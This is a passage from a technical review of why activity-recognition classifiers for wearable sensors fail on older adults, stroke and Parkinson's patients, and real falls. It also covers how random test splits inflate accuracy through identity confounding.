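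Other evidence suggests more agreement. Barsbey and colleagues found that high learning rates helped on every dataset with spurious correlations they tested, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that balancing the groups beat random selection on seven of their ten datasets. Broad changes like these may transfer better than fine distinctions between competing methods. But the benchmarks plant or select cues that differ in strength and availability, so a method that suits one benchmark may not suit another. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method would stop an activity classifier from relying on speed.

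### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Planted cues are often stronger and cleaner than those in ordinary data. The spikes, sine waves and stacked images matched the training label every time, and Waterbirds backgrounds match it 95% of the time, but the speeds of real runners overlap between age groups. Researchers can also delete a planted spike without touching the rest of the signal, but they can't change a runner's speed as cleanly. Experiments with planted cues can therefore show that a network can take a shortcut and which conditions make this more likely, but not how often it happens in practice.

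Kraus and colleagues also tested a cue already present in their data, the speed of a metal press. They recorded the forces in the press at different speeds, such as 80 or 225 strokes per minute, and trained FCN to detect defective production. Speed changes the forces but not the quality of the parts. Test accuracy was 95% when normal and defective runs in the training data had the same speeds, and 66% when their speeds differed. This drop is as large as many of those caused by sine waves, although the 66% is an average over training runs that varied considerably (standard deviation 14 points).

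The cue was natural, but the researchers had chosen recordings in which it was closely tied to the label. The two training sets also contained different recordings, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

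## Activity classifiers tested on people unlike those they were trained on

Researchers can train a classifier on one group of people and test it on another to study the effects of old age or stroke, which they can't add to a recording artificially. Movement speed then varies naturally, along with everything else that differs between the groups. Low accuracy on the new group is hard to interpret by itself, because those people's movements may be hard for any model to classify. A better comparison is between two models tested on the same people, one trained on a different group and the other trained on people like those being tested.

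### Swapping the younger and older groups

In *A comparison of activity classification in younger and older cohorts*, Del Rosario, Wang and colleagues (2014) trained classifiers on each age group and tested them on the other. Twenty people with a mean age of 22 and 37 people with a mean age of 84 carried the same model of smartphone in a front trouser pocket while they stood, sat, lay down, walked, climbed stairs and rode an elevator. *Learning the Orientation of a Loosely-Fixed Wearable IMU Relative to the Body*, which reuses the recordings, describes the younger group as university students and the older group as people living in the community or in retirement villages.

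A decision tree labeled each stretch of about 1.25 seconds. The table gives its total sensitivity, the share of the activities that it recognized.

| | Tested on younger people | Tested on older people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on younger people | 80.9% | 69.2% |
| Trained on older people | 80.5% | 82.0% |

The older group was no harder to classify, since a model trained on other older people did as well on them as the model trained on students did on students. The model trained on students scored about 13 percentage points lower on older people. Its results also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 25 points instead of 9, so it probably worked well for some older people and very badly for others.

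The model trained on older people lost almost nothing when tested on students. *Evaluation of a smartphone human activity recognition application* (Capela, Lemaire and colleagues, 2016) suggests that this is because young people move more vigorously. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the signal's strength is 0.02 g when people stand (g is the acceleration due to gravity), 0.10 g when older people walk and 0.30 g when students walk. A threshold halfway between standing and walking would be 0.16 g for a model trained on students, which would miss the older people's walking. For a model trained on older people, it would be 0.06 g, which works for both groups.

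In the earlier example of walking and running, training on either age group led to errors on the other, because a low threshold classified some young people's walks as runs. Del Rosario and colleagues included no running, so a low threshold could not cause that error. But the older group was also nearly twice as large and may have moved in more varied ways, which could make its model more robust even if speed played no role. The totals don't show which activities account for the drop.

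### A model for young adults, used on people aged 70 to 95

In *Validation of an Activity Type Recognition Model Classifying Daily Physical Behavior* (2023), Ustad, Logacjov and colleagues broke the errors down by activity. They recorded 18 people aged 70 to 95 in and around their homes. Four used a walker, and one used walking sticks outdoors. Each participant wore one accelerometer on the lower back, another on the thigh, and a chest camera that filmed the legs. Two raters labeled the video frame by frame and agreed closely.

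The first model was trained on data from 22 healthy young adults. It computes 161 features from each five-second window and passes them to a large set of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The second model, HAR70+, was trained on data from both the young adults and the older participants. Ustad and colleagues tested it on each older participant after training it on everyone else.

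| | Trained on young adults | Trained on both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 18 people | 91% | 94% |
| Accuracy, without walking aids | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy, with walking aids | 87% | 93% |
| Walking recognized, all | 88% | 95% |
| Walking recognized, with walking aids | 77% | 93% |
| Standing recognized, all | 93% | 87% |
| Lying recognized, all | 79% | 98% |

The 91% accuracy is a fairly small drop from the 96% that earlier work reported for the same type of model on healthy adults, though that work covered six activities instead of four.

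When people were upright, the most common error of the model trained on young adults was to label walking as standing. This fits a speed shortcut, because slow steps produce weaker signals, closer to those of standing, and the error was most common among users of walking aids. Adding older adults' data shifted errors the other way, and the new model more often labeled standing as walking. Lowering the threshold for how strong a movement must be to count as walking would have the same effect.

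Other explanations fit this error too. People who push a walker lean forward and walk differently as well as more slowly, and the five users of walking aids were on average almost nine years older than the rest. Ustad and colleagues counted shuffling on the spot as standing, which left little difference between the two classes. Bouts of standing or shuffling lasted only about four seconds on average, less than one window, so many windows must have contained some of each activity. That makes errors likely at any age. But both models classified the same windows, so mixed windows alone can't explain why their results differed.

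The young adults' model labeled more than 20% of lying as sitting, which speed can't explain. Ustad and colleagues found that this happened when people lay with the upper body slightly raised, typically with their head on the arm of a sofa. The model may have learned that lying means a horizontal back, which would be a posture shortcut or simply the result of a position missing from the training data. Each person lay down only once or twice, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 99% for the share of lying recognized.

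Posture accounts for much of the improvement. Walking filled about half of the recording time and lying down about a tenth. When each activity is weighted by its share of the time, better recognition of walking adds roughly 3.4 points to overall accuracy, better recognition of lying down adds 1.7, and worse recognition of standing takes away 1.3. These approximate figures add up to slightly more than the reported gain of three points, but they suggest that nearly half of the net gain came from recognizing lying down, which does not depend on walking speed.

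In a third error, the model trained on young adults labeled 20 windows in a row, lasting 1 minute and 40 seconds, as cycling while one participant walked with a walker. Ustad and colleagues presume that the forward lean and low step frequency together resembled cycling, but they did not test either factor. Only step frequency concerns pace. The model trained on both groups classified the same stretch correctly.

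Both models could also predict "running", but neither ever did. None of the participants ran, so the study can't show whether the model trained on young adults would have mistaken an older person's run for a walk.

The comparison between the models also has weaknesses. HAR70+ was trained on more people, with deeper trees and a lower learning rate. The ten most informative features differed between the two models, which Ustad and colleagues take as evidence that each population needs its own model. But different settings could also change that ranking, especially if several features carry similar information.

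### Older people's running

Allahbakhshi, Röcke and Weibel (2021), in *Assessing the Transferability of Physical Activity Type Detection Models*, included running. They recorded 33 younger adults (mean age 29) and 30 healthy older adults (mean age 72), each wearing five devices. They trained one model on the younger group alone and another on both groups, then tested both models on older adults left out of training. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

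Adding older adults' data raised accuracy by 4 points when everyone followed the same semi-structured series of activities. The gain was 10 points when the training data also included everyday recordings, and 16 on everyday recordings alone. Age may not be the main reason for the larger gains. The younger adults chose where to make their everyday recordings and labeled the activities themselves, while the older adults stayed in a set area and an observer labeled their activities. Allahbakhshi and colleagues attribute the errors to both age and setting.

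The models confused some older people's running with walking, but not younger people's. Allahbakhshi and colleagues suggest that older people run more slowly, so their running and walking produce similar signals. This explanation is close to Liu and colleagues' account of inter-class interference, but the confusion occurred in models trained on other older adults, so a rule learned from younger people can't be the cause.

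The signals of running and walking may overlap even within one older person, or one older person's run may resemble another's walk. In the second case, each person is a separate domain, and inter-class interference occurs within the older group. Adjusting the model to each wearer would fix only the second problem. Allahbakhshi and colleagues base their explanation on earlier research and did not test it against their participants' running speeds.

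They did give some of their models a direct measure of speed, from GPS. Adding the GPS data raised the accuracy of the model trained on young people by 5 points on older adults in the shared series of activities. If the model had relied on speed in a way that fails for older people, the added measure might have lowered its accuracy. However, the GPS data also included changes in elevation, which help to separate level walking from walking up or down a slope, so the gain could have come from elevation even if speed did some harm.

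### Patients who walk slowly

A stroke can slow walking much more than healthy aging does. *Activity Recognition for Persons With Stroke Using Mobile Phone Technology* (O'Brien, Shawen and colleagues, 2017) compared 15 healthy people (mean age 31) with 30 people who had had a stroke (mean age 61). All wore a smartphone in a pouch at the waist. A model trained and tested on healthy people recognized 73% of each activity on average. The model recognized only 53% when tested on the stroke patients, while one trained on other stroke patients recognized 75%.

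Almost all confusion between moving and staying still went one way. The healthy-trained model labeled 31% of the patients' walking and stair climbing as sitting, standing or lying, but fewer than 1% of their stationary windows as movement. O'Brien and colleagues had also timed each patient over ten meters, so they could relate these errors to walking speed:

| Patient's usual walking speed | Movement labeled stationary, trained on healthy people | Movement labeled stationary, trained on stroke patients |
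|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 m/s | 10% | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 m/s | 30% | 1% |
| Below 0.4 m/s | 51% | 7% |

These results fit the walking-speed explanation better than those of any other study here. The error grows steadily as people slow down, as expected, and mostly disappears when the training data include slow walkers. Across patients, walking speed had a correlation of 0.64 with recognition of moving activities, accounting for about 41% of the variation, but had no significant relation to recognition of stationary ones. Adding more healthy people to the training data stopped helping after about 12, which would make sense if they all lacked the same slow movements.

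The study also used walking speed to measure how badly the stroke had impaired each person's gait. Someone who walks at 0.3 m/s may also drag a foot, take uneven steps or pause between them, and any of these could have caused the errors. The patients were also 30 years older than the healthy group.

The mix of activities differed too. Stationary activities made up 83% of the healthy group's data and 54% of the patients'. A classifier that learned the healthy group's frequencies would start with odds of 4.8 to 1 in favor of "stationary", though the odds among the patients were only 1.2 to 1. On the log-odds scale of the earlier example, this difference adds about 1.4 in favor of "stationary", enough to change the label of many doubtful windows. O'Brien and colleagues used a training method that reduces the influence of common classes, which should remove much of this effect. The different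 mix also doesn't explain why errors increased as patients walked more slowly, unless slower walking produced more doubtful windows.

The same study shows that a similar loss can occur even when the person stays the same. For six of the patients, O'Brien and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's own laboratory recordings. Average recognition was about 20 points lower on that person's home recordings than on recordings from a second laboratory visit. About 40% of movement at home was misclassified as stationary, compared with 7% in the laboratory. Age and impairment were the same in both places, but people may move differently at home, and they labeled their home activities without supervision.

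Pace seems to explain less of the error in people with Parkinson's disease. In *Using Mobile Phones for Activity Recognition in Parkinson's Patients*, Albert, Toledo and colleagues (2012) trained a model on 18 healthy people and tested it on eight patients, all with a phone in a front pocket. It was 60.3% accurate, compared with 75.1% for a model trained on the other patients. The model trained on healthy people recognized 60% of the patients' walking and often labeled the rest as sitting or standing. But walking accounted for only a third of its errors. In most of the others, it confused sitting, standing and standing while holding the phone with one another.

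One of the categories was "not wearing", in which the phone lay on a table, so gait and tremor should have had little effect. Yet the model trained on healthy people recognized this category 96% of the time in recordings from healthy people and only 61% of the time in those from patients. Something other than body movement must have differed between the two sets of recordings, perhaps how the phone lay or how people handled it before and after. The same difference could have caused some of the errors in the other categories.

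### Rules whose thresholds are visible

The cause of an error is easier to find when a person has written the classifier's rule. Capela and colleagues wrote such a rule for a phone worn at the waist and set its thresholds using data from able-bodied people. The first step uses the strength of movement to separate walking and stair climbing from everything else. The second uses the phone's tilt to separate standing, sitting and lying.

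They then tested the rule on 15 new able-bodied people and 15 stroke patients. The first step worked about equally well for both groups, recognizing more than 99% of movement in each. The second step did worse on patients. For standing, the F-score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 0.70 for patients and 0.92 for able-bodied people.

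The strength of movement therefore transferred to the patients, but tilt did not. Capela and colleagues point to uneven posture after a stroke and to patients leaning forward at the dinner table, which made them appear to be standing. The phone also moved or needed repositioning during four patients' trials. The first step may have worked because its threshold left enough room between the weakest walking and the strongest stationary movement. O'Brien and colleagues' model, trained on healthy people, evidently left less room, although the patients in the two studies may also have differed in walking speed.

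Ray, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a Gait Recognition Algorithm for Older Adults Using Mobility Aids*, found a much larger failure with a watch on the wrist. They used an existing rule whose settings came from 20 datasets covering 1,240 healthy people. It labels a stretch of signal as walking if it passes four checks:

1. The movement is stronger than 0.3 g.
2. The main rhythm is between 1.4 and 2.3 cycles per second, the usual range for steps.
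3. Rhythms outside that range are not too strong. In particular, the strongest faster rhythm (a superharmonic) can be at most 1.4 times as strong as the walking rhythm.
4. The pattern lasts at least six seconds.

Ray and colleagues tested the rule on 17 people aged 70 or older. It detected 22% of walking among people with no mobility aid, 4% among cane users and 1% among users of rollators (wheeled walkers). They then searched for better settings and lowered the minimum strength to 0.1 g, widened the rhythm range to 0.8–2.8 cycles per second, and raised the limit on faster rhythms from 1.4 to 77.1. Detection rose to 72%, 64% and 84% in the three groups, but the share of other activities that the rule correctly rejected fell from 99% to 75%.

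The lower minimum strength and the lower bottom end of the rhythm range fit people who walk slowly and gently. The higher top end is unexpected because it would imply faster steps than the average adult's. Ray and colleagues suggest that soft footfalls, surrounded by other peaks in the signal, may only have looked like faster walking. The limit on faster rhythms seems to have mattered most. When they lowered it again, false alarms fell, but detection returned to about its original level. The rule had therefore failed largely because these people's walking contained strong faster rhythms, which the original settings treated as a sign of some other activity.

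Ray and colleagues think these rhythms come from back-and-forth arm movements, partly because brushing teeth and washing hands now triggered false alarms. This explanation fits rollator users less well, since they hold on to the handles and yet showed the largest improvement. The paper also mentions vibration from the walking surface as a source of such rhythms, which might fit these users better. Either way, a speed shortcut would be an incomplete explanation. Because the original rule was set by hand, its failure shows that the cues differ between populations, but not that training tends to select a bad one.

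Step counters use similar thresholds. *A Smartwatch Step-Counting App for Older Adults* (Boateng, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that counts a step whenever the acceleration peaks above a cutoff. The researchers had chosen the cutoff with older adults, but it did not suit the older adults with obesity in a 12-week study. The watch recorded an average of 9,780 steps a day, while a Fitbit on the same wrist recorded 5,797. With a new cutoff and mostly new participants, the watch averaged 7,956 and the Fitbit 6,415.

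Neither device gives the true step count. Boateng and colleagues expected the Fitbit to miss some steps because its makers had developed it with data from younger people. The researchers also suspect that some participants took the Fitbit off earlier in the day. The disagreement between the devices shows that the cutoff mattered, but it doesn't show how many slow steps either device missed.

### Simulated and real falls

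Fall detectors face an extreme version of the same problem, because developers can't safely ask frail people to fall. According to *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection*, most developers test with one to eight healthy young adults who drop onto a pad. Real falls are also rare. About 30% of people over 65 living in the community fall each year, as *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* notes, so recording falls from ten people would require roughly 33 of them to wear a sensor for a year.

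Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published fall detection methods, whose developers had often reported perfect scores on simulated falls, on real falls in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012). The methods detected an average of 57% of the 29 real falls and correctly rejected 83% of other activity, according to the summary in *Challenges, issues and trends in fall detection systems*. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues reviewed later studies in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (2018) and also concluded that detectors developed on simulated falls do poorly on real-world data.

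More careful simulations can apparently help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes laboratory falls designed to copy the most common ways in which older people fall. A detector trained on them caught eight of ten real falls, with no more than 0.15 false alarms an hour. With only ten falls, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%, and the best of the 13 earlier methods had already detected 83%. The simulations may not fully explain the result, because the new detector learned its rule from data, while many earlier ones used fixed thresholds.

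These tests change the person, the event and the landing surface at once, so the detection rates can't show why a detector misses falls. It might rely on the way a young volunteer deliberately lets go, which would be a shortcut, or its training data might have included nothing like a person sliding off a bed.

### Handcrafted features and deep networks

If training tends to select unreliable cues, features that engineers choose in advance might transfer better than those a network learns. Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022) tested this on five public datasets in *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*. They reduced the labels to walking, running, sitting, standing and stairs. One approach computed 192 standard features from each five-second window and passed them to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The others were convolutional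 networks, which learn filters directly from the signal.

Each test used data further from the training data than the last. Bento and colleagues measured how far with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move one set of points onto another. They divided it by the distance between two random samples of the training data, so a ratio near 1 means no unusual difference. The table gives average F-scores for logistic regression and for their basic network, along with distances between the handcrafted features.

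| Test data | Distance ratio | Handcrafted features | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows from the same dataset | 1.0 | 90.5% | 92.1% | −1.6 |
| New people from the same dataset | 1.4 | 87.1% | 80.8% | +6.3 |
| A new dataset, after training on the other four | 2.3 | 71.9% | 66.9% | +5.0 |
| A new dataset, after training on one other | 3.3 | 51.0% | 48.3% | +2.7 |

The network was better only on random windows, where the same people appear in training and test data. Handcrafted features were better in the other three settings. Their advantage was largest for new people in a familiar dataset and smallest in the hardest setting, where both approaches did badly. A hybrid that gave the network the handcrafted features as an extra input scored 85.3% on new people but lost most of its improvement on new datasets.

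Bento and colleagues, who did not look for any particular spurious cue, suggest that networks rely on spurious correlations and simple solutions, while engineers choose features using knowledge that holds across tasks. The linear classifier also has far fewer adjustable weights than the network, so it is less able to fit details of the training data, whether or not those details involve a shortcut. Handcrafted features, too, are affected by speed.

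The new datasets differed in sensor placement as well as participants. One had sensors on the wrist, chest and ankle, while another had phones in a pocket, on a belt, on the upper arm and on the wrist. A model trained on one and tested on the other would have to classify signals from body positions that were not in its training data. Training on four datasets instead of one raised the F-score by about 20 points for both approaches, much more than any difference between the two approaches.

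*Exploring Regularization Methods for Domain Generalization in Accelerometer-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Bento, Rebelo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same data, tried to close the gap with training methods that discourage overfitting. The two best were Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, and sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Either one raised a deeper network's average over the three harder settings from 65.0% to about 66.5%, still below the 70.0% that logistic regression reached with handcrafted features.

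Bento and colleagues also tried methods designed to favor correlations that stay stable across domains. Some of these helped the deeper network, but less than Mixup did. This might mean that unstable correlations were not the main problem, or equally that the methods were poorly tuned, since the team tried only three values for the main setting.

Hasthanasombat, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Domain-agnostic Performance in Activity Recognition using Accelerometer Data*, got a similar result in a narrower test. They used three datasets, all recorded from the right wrist, and the models only had to distinguish walking from climbing stairs. Across all pairs of training and test datasets, a small network given only the low-frequency part of the signal did significantly better than one published deep network and about as well as another.

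Their reasoning closely resembles the shortcut account. They imagine a dataset in which only elderly people walk and only younger people run, so that a model could identify walking by signs of old age. To make such errors less likely, they limited what the small network could learn and removed detail they considered irrelevant to the activity. But slow rhythms still include step frequency, so the network could also learn a rule based on pace. The test, which had only 26 participants and two activities, shows that a simple model can be competitive with deep networks, but it doesn't show that the deep networks relied on the wearer's age.

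*HAROOD* (2025), a later benchmark, also measures the distance between training and test data. Even a precise distance doesn't show why the data differ, because a new sensor position and a new way of walking can both change the signals.

### Separating speed from the other causes

None of these studies matched people by walking speed. A researcher could train a model on young adults, then test it on younger and older people who walk at the same speed. If the model still did worse on the older people, speed alone would not explain the difference. Matching would be difficult for the slowest patients, because few healthy people naturally walk at 0.3 m/s. Healthy volunteers could walk that slowly on request, but their gait might not resemble a patient's usual one.

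Comparing the same person at different speeds avoids most differences between people. Boateng and colleagues came closest to this when they filmed 20 older adults walking at different paces. Their app undercounted steps by 6.7% during normal walking and overcounted them by 8.5% during fast walking. A fixed cutoff would be expected to produce errors in these directions, but the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 33 percentage points. The study did not test slow walking, and the app counted steps rather than identifying activities.

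Feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer, would also help. Ustad and colleagues ranked features by how informative they were overall, but did not identify which ones led the model to label a slow walk as standing. To find out, a researcher would need to examine the misclassified windows and check whether features related to speed favored the wrong label.

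The mix of activities is easier to rule out. A researcher can retrain the model on data resampled to match the target group's mix, then compare recognition of each activity separately. To test how much sensor placement alone changes the results, the researcher could have the same people repeat their activities with the device moved or turned.

It is harder to tell whether an error comes from a shortcut or from a movement that was missing from training. A model may label a patient's walk as standing because it relies on signal strength and ignores a usable rhythm, or because the whole pattern is unfamiliar. One test would be to subtract gravity from a recording of the patient's walk, amplify the remaining signal to the level typical of healthy people, and add gravity back, leaving the rhythm unchanged. If the label then changed to walking, signal strength was responsible for the error; otherwise,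 the model must have relied on something else that the patient's walk lacked. None of these studies ran this test.

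## Test splits that hide reliance on a person's identity

A wearable sensor produces hundreds of windows, or short segments of data, per person. If a developer shuffles all the windows and sets some aside for testing, nearly every participant appears in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then score well partly by recognizing the wearer and using what it learned about that person in training. This distortion, known as *identity confounding*, inflates test accuracy, and the classifier loses that extra accuracy on people who were not in the training set.

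How much a classifier gains from recognizing a person depends on the labels. A diagnosis is usually the same in every recording of a person, so a classifier that recognizes someone from the training data can predict the diagnosis from identity alone. In activity recognition, everyone walks and sits, so identity alone doesn't determine the label, but it can still indicate how each person walks and sits. If some participants never run, or run much more than others, identity also carries some information about the label.

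Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the first case with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 m/s, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2 m/s, and each supplies ten recordings. In one version of the test, the classifier copies the diagnosis of the training recording with the closest speed. A *record-wise* split divides the recordings at random between the training and test sets, so the closest match comes from the same person and the classifier is always right. A *subject-wise* split keeps all of a person's recordings in the same set. If the developer leaves out one person at a time, this classifier is always wrong, because the remaining person closest in speed has the opposite diagnosis. Saeb and colleagues put the subject-wise accuracy at roughly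 50%, which a single speed threshold would give, but under either rule speed doesn't help diagnose a new person.

### How a random split leaks

Developers often test by cross-validation. They divide the data into k folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. With five folds and windows that overlap by half, each neighbor of a test window has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. At least one neighbor is there 96% of the time. Both are there 64% of the time, and the training set then contains every reading in the test window.

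Windows that don't overlap cause a milder version of the problem, since two successive stretches of a steady walk look much alike. In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz (2015) developed a form of cross-validation that avoids the dependence between neighboring windows. With this method, performance on two datasets dropped significantly across a variety of features and classifiers, and it dropped most for long, repetitive activities.

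Keeping neighboring samples together can still leave the same person in both the training and test sets. To prevent this, developers need a subject-wise split, such as leave-one-subject-out testing, in which they train the model on all people but one, test it on the remaining person, and repeat this for each person.

### The size of the inflation

Saeb and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on the public dataset of 10,299 windows from 30 people. With all 30 people, a random forest had an error rate of 7% to 9% under subject-wise splits, depending on the number of folds, and about 2% under record-wise splits. With only two people, the subject-wise error was 27%, but the record-wise error was still 2%. A developer who relied on the record-wise figure would conclude that two participants were enough.

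Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, ran the same comparison on three other datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Kept together in the grouped split | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan (sensors around a home) | Days | 92.9% | 60.1% |
| PAMAP2 (worn sensors) | People | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| MHEALTH (worn sensors) | People | 97.6% | 85.5% |

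The Milan data come from a single home, so recognizing a new home or household can't explain the drop. Each window holds 30 sensor events and moves forward by one, so neighboring windows share 29 events. But overlap doesn't reliably predict the loss. The PAMAP2 windows overlap by about 80% and the MHEALTH windows by only 50%, yet the loss was smaller on PAMAP2. Both grouped tests used just two people, so these figures are rough.

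Tello and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to dependence between windows, and criticize earlier researchers for attributing them only to differences between people. Comparing random and subject-wise splits can't separate these causes, because the subject-wise split removes both near-duplicate windows and people seen in training from the test set. A third split would help separate them by putting the same people in training and test, but in recordings from different times. The drop in score from the random split to this one would measure the effect of near-duplicates, and the further drop on the subject-wise split would measure the effect of having seen the person in training.

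Recognizing the wearer can be useful because it lets a classifier apply the speed threshold that suits that person. A watch that learns from its owner could do this legitimately. Its developer should then train on earlier recordings and test on later ones, since a random split would let the model train on recordings made after the ones it is tested on.

The choice of features may also matter. In results reviewed by Tello and colleagues on UniMiB-SHAR, a smartphone dataset with 30 people, random splits gave higher accuracy in every experiment that used the raw signals, but in only 11 of 16 that used the signal's overall magnitude. Magnitude discards the direction of the acceleration, which carries some signs of how each person carried the phone. This may be why the advantage was less consistent.

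### How common the error is

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 (45%) used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median reported error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. The papers studied different conditions with different sensors, so the split may not explain the whole gap. Other researchers cited the two groups of papers about equally often.

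The practice continued after that review. Tello and colleagues list 18 activity-recognition studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits. They chose these studies because they had the fault, so the list can't be used to estimate how common it is in the field. One of the 18 reported 98.2% accuracy on PAMAP2. *Beyond Confusion* (2024) reports 70% to 80% for an adapted modern model on the same dataset, and notes that models perform especially poorly when researchers separate the training and test data properly. The models and settings differ, but a reader comparing only the accuracy figures would probably pick the wrong method.

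*Model Evaluation Approaches for Human Activity Recognition from Time-Series Data* (Hinkle and Metsis, 2021) warned of the same leak of personal information in small activity datasets. But the review *Machine Learning for Healthcare Wearable Devices* presents the choice of split as a dispute with arguments on both sides.

### The case against subject-wise splits

The dispute began with the peer review of Saeb and colleagues' paper. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains two reviewers' views and a reply.

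Max Little objects that subject-wise splits can overstate a model's error. Suppose each person's recordings cluster around that person's own average but are otherwise independent of one another. A random split then gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as cross-validation theory requires. A subject-wise split violates this requirement by leaving the test person's cluster out of training, so the model may *underfit*, or fail to learn part of the pattern. Little showed clinical data in which a feature's distribution differed for every person left out, while successive recordings from the same person were nearly uncorrelated.

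Gaël Varoquaux agreed that a diagnostic tool for new patients needs a test on new patients. His main complaint was that leaving out a single person makes the test set too small, and he recommended repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data. Saeb and colleagues replied that on a small dataset, a record-wise test would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length.

Little's argument is sound for predicting further recordings from the same people. A clinic needs to know the error on a patient the model has never seen, and if the model has underfitted, that patient will suffer the consequences. Saeb and colleagues' simulation supports this. They generated each feature as

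feature = 0.5β + b·u + c·v + 0.1ε

where β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u varies between people, v varies between recordings, and ε is background noise. They then tested the trained models on ten newly simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people in the dataset rose from 4 to 32, because a larger group makes individuals harder to tell apart.

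### The permutation test

A simulation can't show how much a model relies on identity in a real dataset. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, proposed a test that can. It works as follows:

1. Split the recordings at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label in both sets.
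3. Train a classifier on the shuffled labels.
4. Measure how well it predicts the shuffled labels in the test set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the disease, so a model that could learn only the disease would do no better than guessing. A model that recognizes people can still do well, because each person has the same shuffled label in training and in the test. Chaibub Neto and colleagues measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient's recording a higher score than a random healthy person's. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a median AUC across shuffles well above that indicates identity confounding. The share of shuffles whose AUC is at least as high as the AUC with the real labels is a p-value for whether the model has learned anything about the disease.

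In one simulation, 20 people had correlated recordings, and the disease had no effect on the recordings. The AUC was 0.80 with a record-wise split and 0.57 with a subject-wise split. With shuffled labels and a record-wise split, the median AUC was 0.77, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from recognizing people. Another simulation used clustered but independent recordings, the kind of data Little had described. The disease again had no effect, but the record-wise AUC was 0.89, so independence between recordings doesn't prevent identity confounding.

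A median slightly above 0.5 is harder to interpret. When the simulated people differed only because of the disease, the median was still 0.55. A likely reason is that random shuffles rarely divide the true patients evenly between the two new labels, so the disease still helps predict those labels.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to real recordings, including some from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 11 patients and 11 controls, the shuffled labels gave AUCs centered on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses was in the middle of this distribution, so the high score was not evidence that the model had learned the disease. For a finger-tapping task with equally few people, the real AUC was well above most of the shuffled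 ones, which suggests that the model had learned both disease and identity.

The shuffled AUCs fell as the researchers included more people, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping. They attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. But everyone in the smallest groups had at least 100 recordings, while the largest groups required only ten, so the models may also have had less data to learn from for each person. The analysis found some underfitting with subject-wise splits, as Little had predicted, but not enough to explain the difference in results between the two kinds of split.

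The test doesn't transfer directly to activity recognition, where each person has many labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest restricted permutations as a possible solution but leave them to future work. One version would relabel the activities differently for each person, so that one person's walking is always labeled "sitting" and another's "stairs". A classifier could then predict the new labels well only by identifying the person each window came from. The training and test windows would have to come from different times, or near-duplicates would inflate this score too.

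### Training against differences between individuals

Networks can recognize people from activity data, and even estimate their age, gender and height, according to *Representation Biases in Time-Series Human Activity Recognition with Small Sample Sizes*. This makes it possible to train a network to discard such information. Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, do so with two networks that work against each other. One, the feature extractor, turns each window into a list of features. The other, the discriminator, receives the features of two windows of the same activity and estimates the probability D that they came from one person. The extractor minimizes

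0.2 · L_activity + 0.7 · L_reconstruction + 0.1 · L_adversarial

The first term penalizes wrong activity labels, and the second penalizes features from which another network can't rebuild the original signal. The third is −ln D for pairs from different people. It falls from about 2.3 when D is 0.1 to about 0.1 when D is 0.9, so training pushes the extractor to make two people's walking look like one person's. Both windows in a pair show the same activity, so the discriminator can't use differences between activities such as walking and sitting.

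The table shows accuracy in leave-one-subject-out tests.

| Dataset | People | Activity labels only | Plus reconstruction | Plus adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| REALDISP | 17 | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 90% | 91% | 92% |

More than half of the gain on PAMAP2 came from reconstruction, which doesn't target identity. The adversarial stage also added 150 passes through the data, after only ten in the previous stage. Longer training might therefore explain some of the rest, but another experiment makes this less likely. With two earlier kinds of discriminator, which ignore the activity, and the other networks unchanged, accuracy on PAMAP2 was only 81% and 83%. On MHEALTH, however, one of these discriminators did as well as the new design.

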